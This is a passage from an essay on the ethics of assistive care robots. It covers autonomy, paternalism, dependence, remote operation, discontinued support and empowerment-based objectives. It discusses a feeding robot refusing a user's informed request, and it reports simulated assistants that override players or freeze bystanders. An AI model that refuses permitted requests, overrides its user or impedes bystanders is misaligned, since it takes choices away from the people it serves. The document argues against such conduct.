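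The 2025 interviews about a robot that escorts residents to therapy had a similar outcome. All groups put autonomy above care when a resident refused therapy. Over the interviews as a whole, however, people mentioned competence most often, and they mentioned individuality, trust and safety more often than autonomy. The interviews took place in one nursing home with 23 people, only five of whom were residents.

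Some residents wanted to return to their rooms without the robot. One caregiver objected that "in this case, safety comes first," because certain residents can't judge the danger and might have an accident, and staff might not be able to find them afterwards.

The residents' reasons suggest a way to avoid some of these conflicts. One didn't want to tell the robot where to go, and another didn't want to burden it. Neither seems to have been insisting on a right to risk a fall. Each might be happy to have the robot's company if it already knew the way to her room and someone explained that she couldn't tire it out. A resident who understands the danger and still prefers to walk alone should be able to do so. The caregiver's argument is about residents who don't understand the danger, and the law is disputed in their case.

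### The UN disability convention and impaired capacity

Article 3 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities begins its list of principles with respect for dignity, independence and individual autonomy, "including the freedom to make one's own choices". Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and states must give them access to the support they may need to exercise it. Any measures relating to the exercise of legal capacity must respect the person's rights, will and preferences, be free of conflicts of interest, last as short a time as possible, and be subject to regular independent review.

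In supported decision-making, other people help someone reach and express her own decision. A carer might use pictures, explain one option at a time, or wait until the afternoon, when she is more alert. In substitute decision-making, someone else decides for her, often based on what they think is in her best interests. The committee that monitors the Convention argued in its *General Comment No. 1* (2014) that states must replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making for everyone. If nobody can find out what a person wants despite serious efforts, those around her should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences.

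Not everyone accepts this reading. When Canada and Australia ratified the Convention, they declared that they understand it to permit substitute decisions in some circumstances. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues, in *Reversing Hard Won Victories in the Name of Human Rights* (2015), argued that an absolute ban could leave people with severe mental illness without treatment and so damage other rights, including the right to health. The psychiatrist George Szmukler pointed out that a person's will, meaning her settled values, can conflict with her preferences at the moment. When that happens, a duty to respect both leaves others without guidance on which to follow.

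This problem could easily arise with a wheelchair. Suppose a man with dementia steers towards the front door every evening because he thinks he has to collect his children, who are now in their fifties, from school. His preference is to leave, and his will, if his family are right about him, is to look after his children. Locking the wheelchair would frustrate both. A carer could ask him about the children or go for a walk with him, but a wheelchair can do little more than detect that he is heading for the door and call the carer.

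Impairment is also a poor reason for leaving people out of such decisions. The residents in Viswanathan and colleagues' study sometimes contradicted themselves or couldn't say which mode they liked, but they expressed some preferences clearly, including when they wanted help and when they didn't. They lacked a preference less often as they gained experience with the chair. Supported decision-making about a robot's settings could include letting a person try each one several times before anyone concludes that she can't choose.

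### An order for toast

Suppose the woman at the table has difficulty swallowing, and her therapist has advised her to eat only soft food because she could choke on anything dry. She understands this but tells her feeding robot to bring her buttered toast.

A supporter of hard paternalism could argue that the robot should refuse, because choking can kill within minutes and she cannot clear her own mouth or call for help while choking. Under soft paternalism, the robot may check that it heard her correctly and that she remembers the advice. If she confirms both, it should bring the toast.

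Someone who can feed herself is free to eat toast against advice. Under English law, for example, an unwise decision does not by itself show that a person lacks the capacity to decide. If the robot refuses to feed toast to a user who can't lift it, she loses that decision only because she can't lift the toast. In Collopy's terms, her lack of executional autonomy would reduce her decisional autonomy.

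A human carer may refuse to do something she thinks is dangerous, and a manufacturer might argue that the same should apply to its robot, since the robot would be putting the toast in the user's mouth. But the carer has her own conscience to consider, which the robot lacks. She can also talk it over or find somebody else to help, whereas a user whose robot refuses may have nobody else in the house.

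Perske's argument supports the woman's right to eat toast, but the manufacturer is still responsible for the risks she hasn't chosen. A robot that offers a second bite before she has swallowed the first makes choking more likely without giving her anything she asked for. The robot should therefore cut the toast into small pieces, wait until she asks for more, and back away if she coughs.

*Beneficent Intelligence* counts both controlling one's body and safeguarding one's health among a person's basic capabilities. The two conflict in this case, so the list alone can't resolve it and somebody has to choose. She knows best how much the toast matters to her, and she bears most of the risk.

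Other people may see it differently if the robot isn't hers. The robotics website Robohub ran a poll about a man who has had a stroke and orders his care robot to bring him junk food against his doctor's advice. Who owned the robot made a significant difference to the 325 responses. But the toast is just as dangerous whoever owns the robot, and if owners could decide what it serves, residents who couldn't afford their own would have the least say over what they eat.

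The robot's manner matters too. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) describes a study in which people watched videos of a robot stepping in when something went wrong between a patient and a caregiver. They accepted its intervention when it enforced a safety requirement, but found its other interventions judgmental and commanding. They would have preferred it to give the caregiver a discreet signal. For the toast, this suggests that the robot should give one plain reminder and not comment on each bite. A discreet signal to the carer is more troubling, because it would do to the woman what María's robot did to María. The robot could instead ask the woman in advance to agree to an alarm that goes off if she chokes but does not report what she eats.

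Finally, suppose an infection has left her confused, and she orders toast, forgetting that she choked on some last week. Soft paternalism allows a delay while somebody talks to her. The robot shouldn't decide by itself that she lacks capacity, since slurred speech and unsteady steering may come from her muscles. It can hold the order and call for a person, but if nobody comes, the delay becomes a refusal. She and her carers should therefore agree, while she is well, on who will answer the call, how long she can be kept waiting, and what the robot should bring her in the meantime.

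## How dependence on a robot can narrow a person's choices

A robot can bring toast whenever its user asks and still leave her with less freedom after two years than she had before it arrived. Her carer may visit less often because the robot is there, her hands may weaken because they have less to do, or the manufacturer may close down. Researchers can't observe these changes during an afternoon in a laboratory, and they have rarely followed users of assistive robots for longer than a few weeks. Much of the evidence therefore comes from surveys, other kinds of device, and a few cases reported in the press.

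It also matters what help she would have without the robot, because depending on people can restrict her too.

### Depending on people

Article 19 of the UN disability convention gives disabled people the same right as others to live in the community, with the same choices. States must give them access to support services, including the personal assistance they need to live there and avoid isolation. *General Comment No. 5* (2017), from the committee that monitors the convention, describes personal assistance as human support that the disabled person directs. She controls the money for it, decides who helps her and how, and can recruit, train and supervise her assistants.

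Many people get help on worse terms. The committee's list of what makes a place an institution includes having to share assistants, having little say over who they are, and following a rigid routine regardless of one's preferences. A woman who lives like that may wait forty minutes for tea because the carer is with somebody else. She may drink less in the evening to avoid having to ask for help getting to the toilet at night.

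A robot could considerably improve the position of a person who receives care. Borenstein and Pearson (2010) use the capability approach in *Robot Caregivers* to argue that robots could preserve or expand such a person's freedom, if designers and care providers make that their aim. Some of the literature that Leineweber and colleagues reviewed gives more specific reasons. A robot that lightens carers' work may make it less likely that exhausted carers neglect or abuse someone. A robot's help with visits to the bathroom may ease a strained relationship, and a machine with no interests of its own may intrude less on a person's privacy than a human does. It can also pass the person a tissue at night without their having to wake or thank anyone.

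The committee wrote its conditions for human assistants, but they adapt quite easily to a robot:

| What she controls with a personal assistant | What the equivalent would be with a robot |
|---|---|
| The money for her support | A budget she can move to another robot, or back to human help |
| Who helps her | Which robot she has, and who may connect to it |
| What the assistant does, when and how | Tasks, times and settings that she can change |
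| How the assistant learns the job | A way to teach the robot her own methods |
| How much of the managing she does herself | Help with the settings from someone she chooses |

An arm that obeys her joystick perfectly might still fail every row of this table.

### A day built around what the robot can do

A woman who relies on a robotic arm that handles cups well but paper poorly has to ask someone to open her post, so she might put it off. She might also stop ordering soup because the arm's fork can't pick it up. After a year, her day may consist mostly of things the arm does well, even though nobody has forbidden her anything.

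Even the newest robots do only a limited range of jobs reliably. In September 2026, the Californian company Figure published results from trials in which its humanoid robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes it had not been in before. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the robot completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour. At that rate, if success at each chore were independent of the others, the robot would finish all three in fewer than one home in five. These are the company's own figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that nobody has independently reviewed them. A user who wants a reliable day would sensibly plan it around the chores the robot usually completes.

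No study seems to have measured whether the lives of people with assistive robots narrow in this way. Counting the tasks a robot completes would miss it, because the count goes up when a person drinks more often and does not go down when she stops writing letters. It would be more useful for her to keep a diary for an ordinary week before the robot comes, recording everything she does and anything she wants to do but can't, and to repeat this six and twelve months later. If she has stopped writing letters, someone should ask her why, since she may have lost either interest or the means.

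The remedy is to keep other help available for tasks the robot does badly, and to check from time to time which tasks those are. Leineweber and colleagues recommend periodic reassessment because people's interests can change as they get used to a technology. A woman who first wanted a robotic arm for drinking may want it for painting once she has seen what it can do.

### Losing hours of human help

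Suppose a woman gets 28 hours of help a week, and her carer spends 14 of them on meals. Her funder asks on a form whether she can eat and drink without another person's help. With a feeding robot she can, so the funder takes away the 14 hours. But the carer also opened her letters during lunch and noticed when her skin was getting sore. Someone still has to cook the food, fill the robot's plate and wash its fork.

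Some people hope care robots will reduce staff costs. *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare* (Khaksar, Saplacan and colleagues, 2023), a review of 20 research projects, describes cost reduction as "support or even replacement of trained personnel". This shows what some people expect from robots, but not that anyone has lost hours because of one, and nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

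People have lost hours of care through a similar calculation. In 2016, Arkansas began using software to decide how much home care disabled people would get. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, as Colin Lecher reported in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018). The case didn't involve robots, but it shows how much can depend on the way an assessment turns someone's life into answers on a form.

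People who work in healthcare seem to like care robots as long as staff remain. Londoño and colleagues recruited 298 people for *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. All reported professional experience in healthcare or a connection to it. They watched videos of a robot that delivers supplies, one that lifts patients into bed, one that measures vital signs, and an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer stand and walk.

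Average overall ratings ranged from about 5.5 to 6.6 out of 7. The exoskeleton was rated highest in both groups, and participants judged it significantly more ethical than the lifting robot or the monitoring robot, although the differences were small. They were less sure that they would use such robots in the next year or two. Those averages ranged from 4.3 to 4.9 in the United States and from 3.5 to 3.8 in Mexico and Chile.

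Their comments relate more directly to staffing. One liked the delivery robot because it would "free up a person to work on something else". Another pointed out that a carer would have to watch the lifting robot throughout, so it might save no time. Others worried that automatic monitoring would reduce human contact, or that patients might feel a loss of dignity or autonomy when a machine moved them. Many wanted humans to keep overseeing the robots and stay responsible for decisions about patients' health.

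These were reactions to short videos, and the patients' own views are missing. A patient might prefer the lifting robot because she is tired of hearing two carers chat over her head. Some people would gladly exchange half their care hours for a robot and a kitchen to themselves, and they should be able to. *General Comment No. 5* says that individualised services must not lead to a reduced budget. One way to apply this to robots would be to keep a person's care hours unchanged during a trial of several months, then let her decide whether to give any up or use them for something else. She would also need a quick way to get them back, because a robot that breaks down in the evening leaves her without dinner that night.

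### Abilities that weaken through disuse

A person who has a feeding robot may be able to eat yoghurt with a spoon on her own, slowly and with some spilling. The robot is faster and neater, so she stops feeding herself. A year later her grip is weaker and she can't do it any more, so she depends on the robot more than when she got it.

The evidence that automation has this effect comes mainly from other fields. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with less automation than usual. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, even among those who rarely practised it, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. A robot's user might similarly still be able to steer it but forget which mode turns the wrist. The pilots were healthy,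 however, so the study provides little evidence about muscles and joints that weaken or stiffen without use.

Her carers can lose skills too. A participant in the caregiver study feared that trainees would stop learning to take vital signs by hand. If the staff of a care home no longer know how to feed a particular resident safely, nobody can take over when the robot fails. Leineweber and colleagues also review predictions of "moral de-skilling", in which people who leave care to robots get less practice at compassion, but they warn that much of this literature is speculative.

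A robot can also strengthen its user. Michael Straight, a former jockey who was paralysed from the chest down in a fall, had to pass tests of balance and strength before he could take his exoskeleton home. The Sun Journal reported that he failed them repeatedly but grew stronger and more skilled by practising. He then walked about a thousand steps two or three times a week for nearly ten years. This exercise reduced the spasms in his legs and helped regulate his bowel and bladder. The exoskeleton required effort from him, whereas a feeding robot usually requires very little.

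She could therefore pick one or two things to keep doing herself, such as eating the yoghurt, and give the rest to the robot. With shared autonomy, she could set a lower ceiling on alpha for the tasks she keeps. A therapist could check every few months what she can still do with the robot switched off. But the choice should be hers, because someone with a progressive disease may lose the movement anyway and have better uses for her energy. A robot that withheld help to make her exercise would override her choice for her own good.

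### When someone else is in charge of the robot

Carers may set up the robot, the manufacturer may decide how it behaves, and an operator in another city may steer it. *Preserving Sense of Agency*, a 2025 survey by Claire Yang and colleagues, compared how people would feel about some of these arrangements.

Twenty-one people aged 18 to 34, recruited at an American university, watched a 90-second video of a one-armed mobile robot and then read descriptions of four versions of it. The first was fully autonomous and could start household tasks without a command. The second learned from the user's demonstrations, a professional operated the third remotely, and the user steered the fourth. Participants answered six questions about each version, on topics such as control, predictability and responsibility, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 5.

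Yang and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the ratings. Leaving out trust for the moment, it amounts to:

sense of agency = 3.37 − 0.87 × A − 2.00 × T + 0.98 × A × T

A is 1 if the robot acts on its own and 0 if someone steers it. T is 1 if a third party programs or steers it and 0 if the user does. For the fully autonomous robot, the third party is the manufacturer. The model gives these predictions:

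| Robot | A | T | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user steers it | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| The user programs it | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| The manufacturer programs it | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A remote professional steers it | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |

Control by a third party lowered the rating more than twice as much as the robot's acting on its own. The two effects don't simply add up, however. When a third party is in charge, letting the robot act on its own lowers the rating by 0.87, but the last term raises it by 0.98, so the rating is almost the same whether the third party steers the robot or programs it. For a participant who trusted the third party, the model adds 1.25, which brings the remotely steered robot up to 2.6, about the same as the one the user programs.

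Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot programmed by its user "highly preserved" the sense of agency. It did well compared with the two robots that third parties controlled, but its score of 2.5 is below the middle of the scale. Participants also read that they could use a controller to take over the robot they had programmed, while the description of the autonomous robot didn't mention this option. Some of the difference between the two may come from that option and not from the programming.

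In the second part, participants ranked the four robots for household tasks. The researchers dropped two of the eight tasks because people had misunderstood them. For watering plants and fetching the post while away from home, most favoured the autonomous robot or the one they had programmed. For feeding the dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, they most often ranked the robot they steered themselves highest. Opinions on the remote professional were mixed, and one person compared the arrangement to hiring a pet sitter. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery, a large majority wanted to steer the robot themselves, and the fully autonomous robot ranked last. In general, people wanted more involvement in tasks that seemed riskier, and more when a robot helped than when a person did.

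The researchers did not specifically recruit disabled people, and nobody used any of the robots, so the results apply less well to the woman at the table. She might also want to steer the robot when it handles her medicine, but she might drop the bottle while steering. Some participants ranked the robot they would steer themselves lower because they doubted they could control it well. Others said that deciding to buy a robot would itself give them a sense of agency, but a care home resident doesn't get that if the home bought the robot.

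Still, programming seems promising for people with slow or noisy input, because they only have to steer the arm through a task once. Forty-five minutes of steering is far too long for one slice of toast, but she might accept it if the arm could then make toast her way every morning. She would need to be able to correct one step without repeating the whole demonstration, and to change the routine when she wants something else.

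### A remote operator in the house

At least one robot on offer to households already involves remote operation. NEO is a humanoid made by the company 1X for chores such as laundry and washing up. By autumn 2026, customers could pre-order it for $20,000 or subscribe for $499 a month, and 1X said deliveries in the United States would start that year. Market Business News describes these as company plans, not as evidence that many homes have a NEO. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected the first robots to reach American homes at the end of the year, with human operators steering them for part of the work.

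The first NEO owners will get a robot that does only basic tasks by itself. For harder tasks, they can book a session with a 1X employee, who sees and hears through the robot and controls it with a virtual reality headset. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that in an early test for journalists, with a person steering throughout, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. 1X also uses the sessions to train the robot's software. The company presents remote operation as a temporary stage before full autonomy, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

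NEO's owner has more say than the owner of the remotely operated robot in Yang and colleagues' survey, whose operator could log in whenever the robot was on. She schedules the session and then admits the operator by voice or through an app. Rings of light on the robot's head change colour while a person is steering it. She can mark rooms as off limits, and 1X promises to blur people in the picture. But as SMARTmania points out, blurring faces doesn't hide the letters on the table, and the robot can't clean a bathroom she has marked as off limits.

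These safeguards suit a healthy adult who lives alone better than someone who depends on the robot. Whoever holds the app decides whether to let the operator connect, and for a dependent user that could be her son or the manager of her care home. A blind user can't see the lights, so she would need a spoken announcement when someone connects. Refusing the operator is also harder for a dependent user. Someone who can fold her own laundry loses only a convenience, but a woman who can't reach her own fridge may have to let a stranger see into her home or go without lunch. If she has to book help in advance, she also has to plan her day around a schedule again.

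A human operator still has advantages because he can understand an odd request, notice that the milk has gone off, and attempt a job nobody has programmed. The robot's user would benefit more from this help if she could choose the operator, as she would a personal assistant, get the same one each time, and end the session with a single action that needs no app. The robot should keep doing its basic tasks when she declines an operator's help.

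### When the manufacturer ends its support

A user can lose a working device because a company changes its plans. More than 350 people worldwide received Second Sight's Argus II, an implant that gave blind people a crude form of vision. The company began phasing it out in 2019, then nearly collapsed, and in February 2022 was planning a merger, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*. The intended partner did not make eye implants. Patient Safety Learning, citing an investigation by the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that one patient, Ross Doerr, said Second Sight had contacted none of its patients after its financial difficulties in 2020.

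Anders Sandberg writes in *Your eyes will be discontinued* that patients were left unable to get upgrades or have broken parts replaced. An implant can also fail with little warning. Science Friday recounts that Barbara Campbell had used hers for four years when it beeped and shut down as she was about to go down a flight of stairs while changing trains in the New York subway.

An implant is harder to replace than a robot arm, but Straight had similar trouble with an exoskeleton, which he could take off. In June 2024, the watch that controlled it stopped working. The manufacturer, Lifeward (formerly ReWalk Robotics), told him it no longer repaired machines more than five years old. He tried to repair the watch himself and found a battery online, but not the small part that connected the two. He spent about three months asking for help, and several of his calls went unanswered. "It was like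 being paralyzed all over again," he told the Sun Journal. After a local television station ran the story, Lifeward sent a replacement watch overnight.

The company's chief executive, Larry Jasinski, explained the rule by saying that the American regulator had approved the exoskeletons for five years of use. A worn-out frame could certainly injure someone. But Jasinski apologised, and agreed that replacing the watch would not materially affect the machine's structure. A limit based on the risk of each repair would have kept Straight walking without obliging the company to guarantee an old frame.

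Jasinski encouraged Straight to buy a newer model. These cost about $100,000, and Medicare, the American public insurance scheme, had begun to pay 80%, leaving the buyer to pay about $20,000. Medicare did not cover them for injuries as high on the spine as Straight's, though Jasinski expected it to make an exception. A subscription spreads the cost, but after 40 months a NEO subscriber will have paid nearly as much as a buyer, and she would presumably still lose the robot if she stopped paying or the company stopped offering it.

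Better contracts and laws could prevent much of this. A manufacturer could state how long it will supply parts and updates, give a year's notice before it stops, and set money aside for repairs in case it goes out of business. It could also release its manuals and software tools to independent repairers. Since 2023, Colorado has required manufacturers of powered wheelchairs to supply owners and independent repairers with parts, tools and documentation, the kind of help Straight asked for. Manufacturers should get the user's consent before installing updates that change how the robot moves or what it will do, and should let her return to the old version if the new one doesn't suit her hands.

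The robot should also keep its basic functions when it can't reach the company's servers. A buyer can test this during a trial period by disconnecting the arm from the internet for a day, with a carer in the house, and checking whether she can still use the arm to get a drink.

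## Programming a robot to keep a person's options open

The woman whose letters stay unopened has lost an option, though nobody decided to take it from her. Some researchers want to prevent such losses by programming the robot to keep her able to do as much as possible. The robot would estimate how much she is able to do and choose movements that keep that estimate high, rather than working out her goal and helping her towards it.

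One advantage of a robot that keeps a person's options open is that it could start helping sooner. In a feeding experiment in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), a robot that waited until it was confident of the person's goal helped only 31% of the time, and took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident. The paper's own method, hindsight optimisation, avoids the wait but still needs a list of goals.

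In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) wanted a robot to help a person without needing a list of her possible goals. They imagine a person trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot would need to know her destination to carry her there, but it can move the objects aside without knowing where she is going, and she still makes the journey herself.

### Empowerment in bits

To measure what a person is able to do, Du and colleagues use empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of her actions and the state that results:

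empowerment = max I(actions; resulting state)

Mutual information, I, is the number of bits by which knowing her actions would reduce an onlooker's uncertainty about the result. If the arm goes to the cup whatever she does with the joystick, the onlooker learns nothing about the result from her actions, and her empowerment is zero. The maximum is taken over all the probabilities with which she could choose each action, so empowerment measures what she could bring about, whether or not she is likely to do it.

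Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment* that in a deterministic world, where each action has one definite result, the formula for empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinct states a person can reach. Suppose a wheelchair user can reach four places in her kitchen with three pushes of the joystick. Her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If a robot moves a stool out of the way and she can then reach eight places with three pushes, her empowerment rises to log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

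Each extra bit doubles the number of places, so one new place adds more bits when she has few places. Going from four places to five adds 0.32 bits, while going from 64 to 65 adds about 0.02.

Unreliable control lowers the number too. If a tremor sends one push in ten the wrong way, a choice between left and right is worth 0.53 bits instead of 1. A robot can therefore empower her by steadying her joystick as well as by moving furniture.

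The robot doesn't need a list of goals, but it does need a description of the possible states of the world. If its map of the kitchen records where a person's chair is but not whether her letters are open, opening a letter for her does not add to the options the robot counts.

### Moving boxes without knowing the goal

Du and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid. A simulated person headed for a goal but could not move the blocks that trapped her. An assistant could move the blocks and see where she was, but could not see the goal. It either inferred her goal from her movements or tried to raise her empowerment. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which she got there, with the average number of steps in the successful ones:

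| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two possible goals including hers | 100% (4.4 steps) | 100% (2.6 steps) |
| Goal inference, two possible goals, hers missing | 92% (4.5 steps) | 55% (3.3 steps) |
| Goal inference, every space a possible goal | 90% (4.4 steps) | 50% (2.3 steps) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.2 steps) | 100% (4.8 steps) |

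Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the simulated person's goal. She then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence about what she wanted, so neither of them moved again. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have removed the block, because it was in her way whatever she wanted. But when the list of possible goals was short and correct, goal inference was just as reliable as maximising empowerment and got her to her goal in fewer steps.

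They then tested it on people playing the spacecraft game Lunar Lander. Calculating empowerment during play would have been too slow, so their software simulated ten random continuations from each position and measured how widely the endpoints spread. Twenty people aged 21 to 49 played 50 rounds with a software copilot whose training rewarded this spread and 50 with one whose training did not. They landed 33% of the time with the first copilot and 17% with the second, a statistically significant difference. Players also rated their control higher with the first copilot (4.7 out of 7, against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for asking several questions.

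The first copilot mostly kept the craft steady, but it took away some of the player's sideways control. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight in training, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. A hovering craft can still go to far more places than a landed one.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) added more blocks to the grid and found that an assistant that measured spread did worse than one that moved at random. They instead use effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between what the person does, given how she usually behaves, and what happens later. Software can learn this by watching her, without simulating every possible future.

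Their assistant did better in the busier grids and in three kitchens from Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In the most cramped kitchen, it scored 91, compared with 69 for a random assistant and 5 for the earlier method. In another kitchen, it waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. The cook was a program trained to imitate human players, so it's unclear how well the method would help a person. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) has since applied the same objective to coding assistants.

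### The neighbour who isn't being helped

A robot that clears a path for one resident has to put the boxes somewhere, perhaps in front of her neighbour's door. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated this in 400 randomly generated layouts of a small grid. Each had a user, an assistant trained to help her, and a bystander with goals of his own. They counted the layouts in which the bystander had less effective empowerment than he would have had with an assistant that moved at random:

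| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

They suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because his movements made the user's goal harder to infer. The other assistant planned on the assumption that he would wander at random, so it gained little by freezing him.

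Some of the losses came from neglect. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left him there because the user never needed to enter that corner. A random assistant would sometimes have freed him by accident. The paper counts any drop, however small, so a rate near 50% does not show that bystanders usually lose out, though the 96% rate is much stronger evidence.

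Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. An assistant trained only to empower the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of 110 layouts. Maximising the sum raised it in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer of her goals.

A simple total can also hide a large loss. Suppose two residents have 1 bit each, and the robot can raise its user to 4 bits by leaving her neighbour with none. The total goes from 2 to 4, so the robot does it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a formula that gives more weight to whoever has least:

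combined power = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξ × that person's bits))

The designer sets ξ (xi), which controls how strongly the formula protects the worst off. With ξ at 1, the combined power starts at 0 and falls to about −0.09, so the robot leaves the neighbour alone. No gain for the user could make up for the neighbour losing his last bit of power.

In a care home, a designer can protect some of a person's options without a formula by forbidding the robot to block doorways or hold anyone still. Staff can check such a rule more easily than a value of ξ.

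None of these experiments used a physical robot. The only human participants were the 20 Lunar Lander players, and Du and colleagues don't report whether any of them had a disability.

### What a count leaves out

Economists reached the trouble with counting options long before anyone put it into a robot. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank menus by the freedom they offer, and started from three assumptions that look harmless:

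- Two menus with one item each offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice. Van Hees, in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, gives this assumption its name, indifference between no-choice situations.
- A menu with two items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which offers more freedom.

Together, these conditions force the ranking to depend only on the number of items, a result Pattanaik and Xu themselves call naive. Soup alone ranks equal to toast alone, so when porridge is added to both, soup and porridge ranks equal to toast and porridge. Porridge alone ranks equal to yoghurt alone, so when toast is added to both, toast and porridge ranks equal to toast and yoghurt. Soup and porridge must therefore rank equal to toast and yoghurt, and the same steps work for menus of any length.

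In a deterministic world, empowerment ranks situations in the same order as a count of reachable outcomes, because it is the logarithm of that count. A robot arm that can reach eight kinds of biscuit scores 3 bits, while one that can reach a cup, a letter, a telephone and a light switch scores 2.

Amartya Sen replied that freedom can't be judged without asking what the person values. Someone choosing among three dishes she finds disgusting is less free than someone choosing among three she likes. The reply is convincing but hard to turn into a formula. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* examines his suggestion to supplement a freedom ranking with preferences. The combined ranking can rank menu A equal to B and B equal to C, but A above C. To rule this out, the person's preferences over menus must already favour the ones with more freedom.

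Another response is to reward variety. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, compares counting options with ranking menus by the range they cover. The spread of endpoints that Du and colleagues used in Lunar Lander is also closer to a range than to a count. But their spread is based on distance, so a biscuit and a letter lying side by side on a table would be nearly the same option.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that an assistant maximising a person's empowerment can choose a control that broadly influences things irrelevant to every goal over one that would let the person reach every goal. For example, it might give someone a dial that sets a lamp to a thousand different shades instead of a robotic arm that can fetch her cup and her letter.

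More encouragingly, *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves that in worlds with a finite number of states, high empowerment guarantees a person some ability to pursue whichever goal comes up, provided her future goals are spread evenly. If they are not, it may give her none. Most people's goals are very uneven. For example, someone who wants tea every morning has probably never wanted the robot's gripper to touch the ceiling.

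### Counting goals instead of states

Heitzig and Potham count goals. For every goal a person might have, the robot estimates her chance of attaining it if she tried, then calculates:

power = log₂ (sum over goals of chance^ζ)

The exponent ζ (zeta) must be above 1, which favours a few reliable options over many doubtful ones. The suggested value is 2. With that value, and ignoring a small discount for delay, two goals a person is sure to attain are worth 1 bit, and so are eight goals with a 50% chance each.

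The formula takes mistakes into account, so a longer menu isn't always better. Suppose the woman picks the dish she wants 90% of the time from a menu of two, and a longer menu gives her more ways to slip. With ζ at 2, their model of choice gives:

| Dishes on the menu | Chance she gets the one she wants | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 0.70 bits |
| 4 | 75% | 1.17 bits |
| 8 | 56% | 1.34 bits |
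| 16 | 38% | 1.17 bits |

The robot would offer eight dishes, and she would get the wrong one nearly half the time. Most people would surely prefer a shorter menu, or a second page. The best menu has four dishes when ζ is 3 and two when ζ is 5. So ζ sets how many wrong dishes she should tolerate for the sake of variety, and she can judge that better than the designer can.

The formula also treats all goals alike, so Sen's objection still applies. Heitzig and Potham chose this deliberately because people's goals change and are hard to identify, but they say the measure could include what a robot learns about a person's actual goals. The robot would then be inferring goals again, though a wrong guess might do less harm if the measure still gave every other goal some weight. The work so far consists of proofs and toy examples.

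### A wrong picture of what she can do

Every version of the measure depends on a model of the person. The assistant in Du and colleagues' grid assumed that the person could move into any free space next to her. A robot with the same assumption might clear a path to four more places in a wheelchair user's kitchen and add a bit to her score, even though the path has a raised threshold that her wheelchair can't cross. She would gain nothing, and the robot might have blocked a path she uses.

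Effective empowerment avoids this by learning from what she does, but it gives no weight to what she has stopped trying to do. If she hasn't gone near the bookshelf since the arm arrived because the arm can't reach it, clearing the way to the shelf adds little to her effective empowerment. Someone who always does the same thing has an effective empowerment of zero, however many alternatives she has, because an onlooker could already predict her actions.

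Unsteady hands can also be modelled as poor judgement. Suppose a person has a tremor and hits the wrong button so often that she gets the dish she wants from a menu of two only 75% of the time. With ζ at 2, the best menu in Heitzig and Potham's model shrinks from eight dishes to two. But she knows what she wants, and larger buttons would help her far more than a shorter menu.

A better model of the individual person would remove some of these errors. *GRACE* (2025) describes software that predicts how far someone can move and uses the prediction to decide where a robot should hand her an object. In a study with a real robot, personalised predictions improved success and the users' sense of agency. The participants had simulated impairments, so the study doesn't show how well the software would predict the reach of someone whose strength varies from hour to hour. A therapist could check a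 robot's model of a person by asking the robot to list the places that person can get to, then going round them with her.

### When she has made up her mind

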